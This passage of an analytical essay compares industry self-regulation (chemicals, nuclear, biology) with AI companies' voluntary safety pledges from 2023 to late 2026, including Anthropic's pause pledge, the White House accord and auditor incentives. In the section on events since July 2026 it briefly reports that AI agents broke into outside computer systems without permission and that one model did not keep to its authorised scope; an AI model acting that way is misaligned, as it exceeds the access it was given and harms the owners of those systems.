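| Recombinant DNA rules | An escaped organism; later, laws against their research | University committees and the NIH | Could lose their grants |
| Responsible Care | A bad public image and stricter regulation | The companies themselves, then other members, then paid auditors | Informal pressure; no expulsions in the first decade |
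| Nuclear operators' institute | Another accident that would shut every plant | Teams from the institute and other operators | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums, referral to the NRC |

The strongest penalty available to the biologists and the nuclear operators already existed. Scientists needed grants and power companies needed licences, so both groups could rely on the authority of the agencies that issued them to enforce their codes. The British army used its power over officers' careers in much the same way to discourage duelling. A chemical company that lost its trade association membership would have been embarrassed, but it could still have sold chemicals.

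### When acting first pays

Michael Givel (cited in Gamper-Rabindran and Finger) used confidential industry documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. Even if he is right, the public might still have gained from the program. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) examines this possibility with a model in which people must spend time and money to win a law. If firms clean up enough beforehand, people will decide a campaign is not worth the trouble.

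An example with invented figures shows the reasoning. Each unit of pollution removed is worth 2 to the public and costs the firms 1. If the firms do nothing, a campaign will produce a law that removes 60 units, and the firms will waste another 10 fighting it, so the law costs them 70. Now suppose that they have already removed z units. They have less left to fight over, so a campaign would now win a stricter law, which removes 60 + z/5 units in all. If a campaign costs the public F, people will stay at home when

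2z ≥ 2(60 + z/5) − F,

which means that z must be at least (120 − F) / 1.6. The firms will act first if this costs them less than 70.

| Cost of a campaign (F) | Voluntary cut needed | What the firms do | Public's net gain | Public's net gain if firms could not act first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | Wait for the law | 120 | 120 |
| 40 | 50 | Act first | 100 | 80 |
| 100 | 12.5 | Act first | 25 | 20 |
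| 130 | None | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

When a campaign costs 40, the firms pay 50 instead of 70 and the public is better off by 20, even though the firms remove 10 fewer units than the law would have required. Both sides save the cost of a political fight. The public gains because the firms' early efforts also improve what it could win by campaigning, so the firms have to offer the public more than the original law was worth. Maxwell and colleagues describe this as overinvesting to raise the welfare of a rival, in this case the public.

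If organising is very easy, the firms would have to do so much that they prefer to wait for the law. If it is too hard, they can ignore the public. Between these extremes, they do less as campaigning becomes more expensive. When a campaign costs 100, they remove only 12.5 units instead of 60. The public as a whole is still slightly better off, but people living next to a plant, who might have left the campaigning to others, would much prefer the law.

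The bargain also requires that the public can see how much the firms have done and that the firms cannot easily undo it. A chimney filter meets both conditions fairly well, but Responsible Care's pollution code met neither, because it promised no particular reduction and left companies to assess themselves. A company could calm the public with the promise alone. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, add that the effect on social welfare depends on which policies the regulator can use in response.

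Maxwell and colleagues also tested whether firms respond to the threat of regulation. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups to measure the threat, and found that firms reduced their toxic releases more where membership grew faster. Conservation groups may also grow where residents complain more or officials enforce existing laws more strictly, so the threat of new laws may not be the only cause. The evidence covers firms' releases whether or not the firms had signed a code, so it is compatible with the poor record of Responsible Care. A company worried about regulation could clean up its plants without joining, or join and leave them as they were.

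## What AI companies promised and kept, 2023 to June 2026

AI companies began making safety promises before their industry had suffered an accident like Bhopal or Three Mile Island. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the White House eight voluntary commitments about their generative models, which produce text, images or sound. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out the commitments and check how well the companies kept them. The companies promised to:

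- have their own staff and outside experts attack their models to look for dangers, such as help with biological weapons or hacking (called red-teaming)
- share information about risks with governments and with each other
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- help people recognise AI-made audio and images, for example with watermarks
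- publish what their models can and cannot do
- study risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy and children
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about it

These promises were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so it did not apply to a new model that was slightly weaker. For the September group, the White House changed this to models more powerful than each company's own best.

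The White House set up no system for monitoring whether the companies kept their promises, and only the promise of public reporting required them to publish anything.

### Scores for sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, using the White House's own wording where they could. Two of them separately answered every question for all 16 companies, giving 480 answers each. They agreed on 363, about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. The team accepted only evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis.

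| Signed | Company scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The average was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 marks. (In one passage the article gives Palantir and Scale AI 37 per cent each, but the group average matches the higher figures.)

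Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 per cent and the other companies 41 per cent. But all six members were among the seven earliest signatories, so it is hard to tell whether joining the forum made any difference. Inflection, the seventh, was not a member and scored no better than Adobe, but one company is very little evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already suited the way the first group did business. Responsible Care raised a similar problem, since the companies that joined differed from the others from the start.

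The results also varied widely from promise to promise.

| Promise | Average score | Companies with full marks | Companies with no marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92% | 14 | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 1 | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 1 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 2 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 2 | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 | 5 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 3 | 8 |
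| Security of model weights | 17% | 0 | 11 |

Watermarking scored so well partly because companies that make no audio or images received the points automatically. The eight that do make them still averaged about 84 per cent, the best result for any promise, and only Apple scored zero.

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Far fewer earned the marks that required them to open up to outsiders or give up some control. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models directly, and only they showed that their red-teaming covered all the dangers the White House had listed. No company earned the mark for helping citizens understand the technology.

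OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest on the security of model weights, with two marks out of three each. The article counts Palantir among the eleven companies with no marks, but one of its tables shows Palantir with full marks. Using that score would raise the average to 23 per cent.

### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero for a promise if they found no published proof that the company had kept it. The company may have broken the promise or kept it without saying so. Companies have good reason not to disclose how they guard their model weights, because the details could help a thief. They may also lack permission to reveal what they have told a government.

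A company's silence is stronger evidence that it broke a promise when companies that keep that promise usually say so publicly. If 60 of 100 companies protected their model weights properly but only 30% of those published proof, 18 would earn the mark. Of the 82 that scored zero, 42 would have kept the promise. If 60 of the 100 also rewarded people who report flaws, and 90% of those published the fact, 46 would score zero, and only 6 of them would have kept the promise.

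These figures are invented, but Wang and colleagues make the same point about rewards: a company has good reason to advertise them, since people will not report flaws for a reward they have never heard of. The 34 per cent average for rewards is therefore better evidence of broken promises than the lower average for security.

The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the mark for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. All 16 companies earned the mark for joining an information-sharing forum just by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Some promises were so vague that two careful readers could disagree about what counted as keeping them.

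Even a perfect score would not show that a promise had changed what a company did, because the company might have tested its models and reported their abilities anyway, and there is no comparison with similar companies that did not sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, explaining what they did to meet each one.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

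The next promises were more specific about extreme dangers. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included most of the large American developers, as well as Mistral AI of France, Zhipu of China, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies signed later.

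*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, according to an unofficial copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep the risks below the thresholds, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

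Each company set its own thresholds, with advice from its home government where appropriate, and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. It could withhold details from the public if they were commercially sensitive or if publishing them would increase the risk, but it was still supposed to share them with trusted bodies such as its home government. It could change its approach as the science developed if it publicly explained why. The signatories did not agree to any penalties.

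Anthropic had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. The frameworks tie safeguards to what a model can do. For example, if a model could help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, the company must block dangerous requests and guard the model's weights more closely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that the frameworks also provided for halting development if the safeguards were not good enough.

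The Paris deadline had some effect. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 all published frameworks around the time of the summit. But The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported in the month of the summit that most of the original 16 had not done everything they promised. By December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had not. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight, including the three Chinese signatories, as having broken their word.

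*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the 12 published frameworks and found commitments so vague that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18 per cent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would score 54 per cent.

The most recent check is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on all their safety practices. On safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework 16 months after the deadline.

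The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly and let customers build their own controls. That may be a fair complaint about the grades, but it doesn't change whether Mistral published the framework it had promised in Seoul.

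The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first policy in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In October 2024 it restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", as quoted in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic sets out measures the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risks low, but says that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

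In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including software that blocks dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic (2026) says its old policy pushed it to develop these safeguards, and that it managed the change at reasonable cost. The company never reached the point where it would have had to pause.

Anthropic gives three reasons for changing course:

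1. **The tests were unclear.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high either, and larger laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
2. **Governments moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that evidence of danger would persuade them to act, but the political mood had turned towards competition and growth.
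3. **One company could not meet the highest standards alone.** Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's main argument is that the world could become more dangerous if one developer stops while others continue. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

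This depends on how the others would react. Suppose that a careful company puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent if everyone continues, 12 per cent if it alone stops, and 2 per cent if everyone stops. Let p be the chance that the others will follow if it stops first. Stopping then leaves an expected risk, in per cent, of

2p + 12(1 − p),

which is less than 10 when p is more than 0.2. With these invented figures, a company that sees at least a one in four chance of being followed should stop, while one that sees a one in ten chance should continue. Anthropic does not estimate this chance. The figures also assume that the company really is more careful than its competitors. Each developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, nobody will stop, even if every one of them would prefer a joint pause.

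Anthropic also has a commercial interest in continuing, so a company that cared only about profit would have dropped the pledge too. The timing suggests self-interest, because Anthropic's professed belief in catastrophic risk had not weakened, while stronger competition had made a pause more expensive. But if Anthropic is right that a pause by one company would protect nobody, a company acting from conviction might have made the same decision.

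Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some outsiders now regard AI companies' safety commitments as worthless. He also reports that many expect Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business. He asks why any other company should make the commitment if Anthropic cannot.

Anthropic can answer that it announced the change openly and before the situation it feared had arisen, but the pledge was meant for that situation. Competition was already fierce in 2023, and a promise to pause is only needed when a company would lose something by stopping. One of Anthropic's board members defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. However, a promise gives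 no protection if the company that made it can release itself. Anthropic's executives could propose changes to the policy and its board could approve them. Unlike Schelling's house buyer, the company had no third party to enforce a penalty if it broke its promise.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic did keep some promises to delay, but they now depend on what other companies are doing.

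| Situation | What Anthropic promises in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will soon, and is clearly ahead of everyone | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
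| A close competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The second row describes mutual restraint, like the oath at Beauvais, under which a knight kept the peace only towards those who kept it with him. A knight could easily tell whether his neighbour had burned a mill, but Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. A single careless competitor is also enough to release Anthropic from its commitment.

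Version 3.0 also added some duties. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Once a model could greatly speed up AI research, an outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must assess any report that leaves out important information, and publish the findings. A third party will also check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. These provisions make Anthropic's conduct easier to see, but the reviewers cannot stop a release. The chief executive and another senior officer decide whether to release a model, and they need the board's approval only if they rely heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous.

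OpenAI had given itself a similar exception in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It promised first to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's requirements stand until a competitor releases such a system, whereas Anthropic promises to delay only in the favourable situations in the table. OpenAI's promise is stronger as written, but both companies decide for themselves when the exception applies.

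OpenAI's clause might slightly discourage a competitor from relaxing its safeguards, because the competitor would gain less if OpenAI then relaxed its own. But much of the added risk from OpenAI's response would fall on the public, whereas knights' retaliation hurt the man who had broken the peace.

By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all of them wanted companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time and under terms that outsiders could verify. None offered to stop first, much like officers who disliked duelling but did not want to be the only one in the regiment to refuse.

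### Preparing for law, or delaying it

Voluntary promises may still be useful if they lead to good laws. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris summit, Wildeford argues that legislators need evidence that a rule works before they impose it on everyone. Rules written too early can do harm, and he cites American environmental reviews that have delayed clean energy projects for years. Airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations, and regulators later built on those practices. AI companies could likewise try out tests and safeguards, which governments could then make compulsory.

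Wildeford adds that a promise can have legal force before any new law passes. When courts decide whether a company has been negligent, they often look at what similar companies do. If most developers test their models for dangerous abilities, a developer that does not will find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care. Governments and the public may also act if a company breaks its promise.

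Events have partly proved him right. Anthropic says the voluntary frameworks helped shape laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice for AI. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, also describes them as a foundation. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the measures do call for developers to write and publish frameworks much like the ones they already had. Legislators adopted the practice of publishing frameworks, but the pledge to pause, which would have been a much greater sacrifice for the companies, did not last long enough for anyone to learn how it worked in practice.

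Wildeford also gives reasons not to rely on promises. In 2018, after employee protests, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew that promise in 2025, citing competition and world politics. Companies that take fewer precautions can gain on more careful ones. People have been able to learn from disasters in other industries. Pennsylvania, for example, passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapse killed 78 people in 1911. But a sufficiently bad AI disaster might leave no chance to learn. AI is also developing much faster than aviation did, so laws that grow slowly out of custom could come too late. He concludes that voluntary commitments are a good start but that governments will soon need stronger measures.

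Critics who think promises delay law also argue that a public commitment can make the problem look solved. Wang and colleagues warn that it can give the illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing. The company may then tell legislators that they need not intervene, as biologists did in 1977 by pointing to their existing guidelines. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the conduct and lobbying of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their leaders' reassuring public statements. The institute urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to bring their policy positions into line with their safety commitments.

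It is hard to prove that the promises delayed legislation, because nobody knows what Congress would have done without them. Anthropic blames an anti-regulatory political climate, which could have held up legislation even if companies had promised nothing. Binding rules can also disappear. The White House rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but never formally cancelled the voluntary commitments of 2023.

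The critics have a stronger point about timing. The bargain that Maxwell and colleagues describe requires voluntary action to be visible and hard to undo. The companies' frameworks were often too vague to check, and four leading developers weakened their pause pledges while governments, as Axios observes, still had no durable alternative in place. This retreat could also weaken the legal protection that Wildeford describes. If courts judge reasonable care by what other companies do, a developer that refuses to pause can now point out that its main competitors have stopped promising to.

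## AI companies and restraint since July 2026

By June 2026 the leading AI companies were saying they would slow down if their competitors did the same. That summer several of them disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had entered outside computer systems without permission. Over the next few months the companies paused some of their work, promised to let outside evaluators in, and signed an accord with the White House. Most of these steps required the companies to give something up, but they usually decided when the restraint would end, and outsiders could check very little of it.

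### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the next day the statement had more than 1,200 signatures, some from senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers wanted a way to slow down if it ever became necessary, but they gave up nothing themselves.

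They also risked less than employees usually do when they criticise their industry, because the letter was closer to a shared company position than to a staff revolt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

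The signers said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but that may not be quite right. If each company would stop once the others did, they are more like the duelling officers, and they mainly need a reliable way to see what their competitors are doing. In a true prisoner's dilemma, they would also need a penalty for cheating.

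### Pauses in the summer and autumn

Altman said that the July break-in by OpenAI's agents had forced the company to pause its model training. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that OpenAI slowed its wider development work. Other pauses followed at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nearly all the details come from the companies' announcements, but the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news of the shelved release.

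| Company and date (2026) | What it gave up | For how long | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Mainly OpenAI |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Mainly OpenAI |
| Anthropic, August | External cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Mainly Anthropic |
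| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards | Mainly OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | The October public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given | Anyone, because a release is public |

These pauses slowed the companies in a close race but also served their interests. An agent that breaks into other firms' computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and investigations. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, which would also make it a poor product. Even a company with no concern for the public might therefore have held it back.

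On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Asking for a law required no immediate sacrifice from the company, and such a law would also bind its competitors.

### Amodei's proposal and the embedded evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that safety work could not keep up. He proposed three steps:

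1. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits, with help from their governments.
3. The United States would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Holland & Knight explain that the evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety rules, report incidents as they happened and assess its models independently. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large American banks. The comparison makes the proposal sound somewhat stricter than it is, because Anthropic invited its evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement, while a bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave.

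Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the general idea. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding models would do little to reduce the danger Amodei described, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

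Governments were less enthusiastic. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

The pledge on embedded evaluators had no end date and required the companies to give up some secrecy. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have not provided the full access they promised because they want to protect their intellectual property, though he still thinks the arrangement is useful. But an evaluator who cannot see everything may not know what is missing, so the limits on access matter most when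 a company has something to hide.

### A six-week delay

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, or how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. It would wait longer if its safeguards were still inadequate in January.

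Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work, and was moving more than a hundred others.

The delay probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. Small-scale research continued, so the company should begin its training run in January with better methods than it had in November. It also kept selling new products. The Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month.

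Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks earlier, and they rose 5 per cent on the day of the essay. This is weak evidence that the delay cost the company little, because investors were also reacting to other news. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

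Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. The pause gives human researchers time to study the new model before it helps to build another. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference makes sense if companies can accept a long wait only when their competitors have to wait too.

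People outside Anthropic cannot easily see when it starts a training run or which model its researchers are using. Embedded evaluators could check both, if their access includes that information.

### The accord of 29 September

Between Amodei's two essays, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. As the National Law Review describes it, each company should have four layers of control:

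- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, both during training and after release. The controls cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from entering other systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** The auditor independently assesses the same controls.
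- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

The accord has no end date but also no legal force. It sets no penalty and names no agency to supervise the companies. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and they acknowledged in the text that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

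The accord gives outsiders and directors a larger role inside the company than the White House commitments of 2023 did. But the companies that signed in 2023 promised to report publicly on their models, while the accord does not require anyone to publish an audit. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but are not among the accord's six companies.

Members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters. SpaceX represented xAI.

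| Date | Target |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check. If a company has no auditor on 1 January, it will have missed a target, and journalists can ask about it. However, the targets are mostly about whether a body exists, and a company could meet all of them without changing how it trains a model. The auditors may also be in place a month before the standards are. Until the standards are ready, an auditor can test only whether a company follows its own existing rules.

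### Who counts as independent

The accord does not specify who may audit, what independence means or how an auditor should handle a conflict of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in *Fortune*, Desai (2026) calls this a critical gap. Two companies could both claim to have kept the promise even if one commissioned a thorough audit and the other a superficial one. An audit firm might help design a company's controls and then audit them. It might also accept an assignment that leaves out the most serious risks, and customers could mistake its favourable report for a general endorsement.

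Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties, published methods and independent reviews of their work. She runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would profit from rules that favoured accredited firms. Her description of the gap is still accurate. The National Law Review makes the same criticism and adds that an auditor the company hires and pays is different from one a government agency appoints.

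A simple calculation shows why the choice of auditor and the publication of reports matter. Suppose an auditor expects to earn F from future work for a company, and that p is the chance of losing this work after a critical report. Let L be what the auditor would lose if people learned that it had hidden a danger, and q the chance that they would learn it. An auditor who cared only about money would report the danger when

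qL > pF.

With invented values of 50 for F and 200 for L, the results are as follows.

| Arrangement | p | q | Expected loss from reporting | Expected loss from hiding | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses auditor, report stays secret | 40% | 5% | 20 | 10 | Hides the danger |
| Company chooses auditor, report is public | 40% | 20% | 20 | 40 | Reports it |
| Outside body chooses auditor, report stays secret | 4% | 5% | 2 | 10 | Reports it |

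Publication helps because other experts can compare the report with what happens later. If an outside body appoints the auditor, the company has less power to punish the auditor for being honest. The accord requires neither publication nor outside appointment. Professional pride might keep some auditors honest even under the arrangement in the first row, but the public could not tell which ones.

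Critics have already questioned the evaluators' ties to Anthropic. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, claims that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. It also says the nonprofit METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

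A contract worth $200 million a year would make F very large and give the evaluator a direct reason to please Anthropic. A shared funder and a family connection are weaker evidence of bias, because METR would not lose a fee by criticising the company. These ties may still affect which evaluators Anthropic trusts enough to invite.

### Do the rules protect the leaders?

A company that is ahead has a reason to favor rules that make it harder for rivals to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. The American Conservative goes further and argues that Amodei's plan would create a cartel, because only established companies could afford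 to follow the new rules. It also suggests that Anthropic would benefit from any rule that hindered open-source models, which others can copy and adapt.

Whether this is right depends on the rule. An audit costs roughly the same whatever the client's revenue. If it costs $20 million, that is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 20 per cent for a start-up with revenue of $100 million. Desai favours stricter audits but warns that smaller developers must be able to afford them.

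A waiting period can have the opposite effect. Suppose the leader produces a new generation of models every six months, and a rival works at the same speed but is four months behind. If a rule adds two months to the leader's cycle but not the rival's, the gap shrinks to two months after one generation and disappears after two. In practice the leader would lose less ground, since it could continue its research with older models. But a rule that applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's 14-day trial does, delays the leader more than its rivals until one of them catches up and has to wait too.

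Amodei's proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News, which would spare most start-ups. A new company with enough money to approach the frontier would still face the full cost of complying just as it became a serious competitor. A safety standard that required developers to withdraw dangerous models might also exclude open-source developers, even if nobody intended it to, because model weights can't be recalled once published.

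Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support for Amodei's September essay. His closest rivals would have had good reason to oppose pacing if it simply preserved Anthropic's lead. Their support is weaker evidence that pacing wouldn't shut out newcomers, since all four companies would benefit from keeping them out. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate the frontier and that the others will find it hard to catch up.

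Amodei gives a different reason why being ahead helps, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a leading company adopts a safety practice, others copy it so as not to lose staff, customers or public approval. If new recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he claims that those companies almost always take more interest in it afterwards. On the day the essay was published, OpenAI promised to match the evaluator pledge, which fits this account. But Amodei admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that the strategy makes competitors race to build more powerful AI as well as to improve safety, and that even the best current practice falls far short of what is needed.

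Amodei and Karpf both want outside rules. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Karpf's remaining objection is that the head of a leading AI company should not have so much influence over those rules.

### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

Even if every company wanted to slow down, an agreement to do so together might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to restrain trade by agreement. According to Holland & Knight, courts treat price-fixing and bare limits on output as illegal in themselves, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

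A court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output, because the companies would agree to produce new models more slowly. Amodei suggested limiting the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Each limit would raise antitrust questions. He acknowledged the problem in a footnote and suggested that the government could act as mediator or waive antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection to companies that work together on research.

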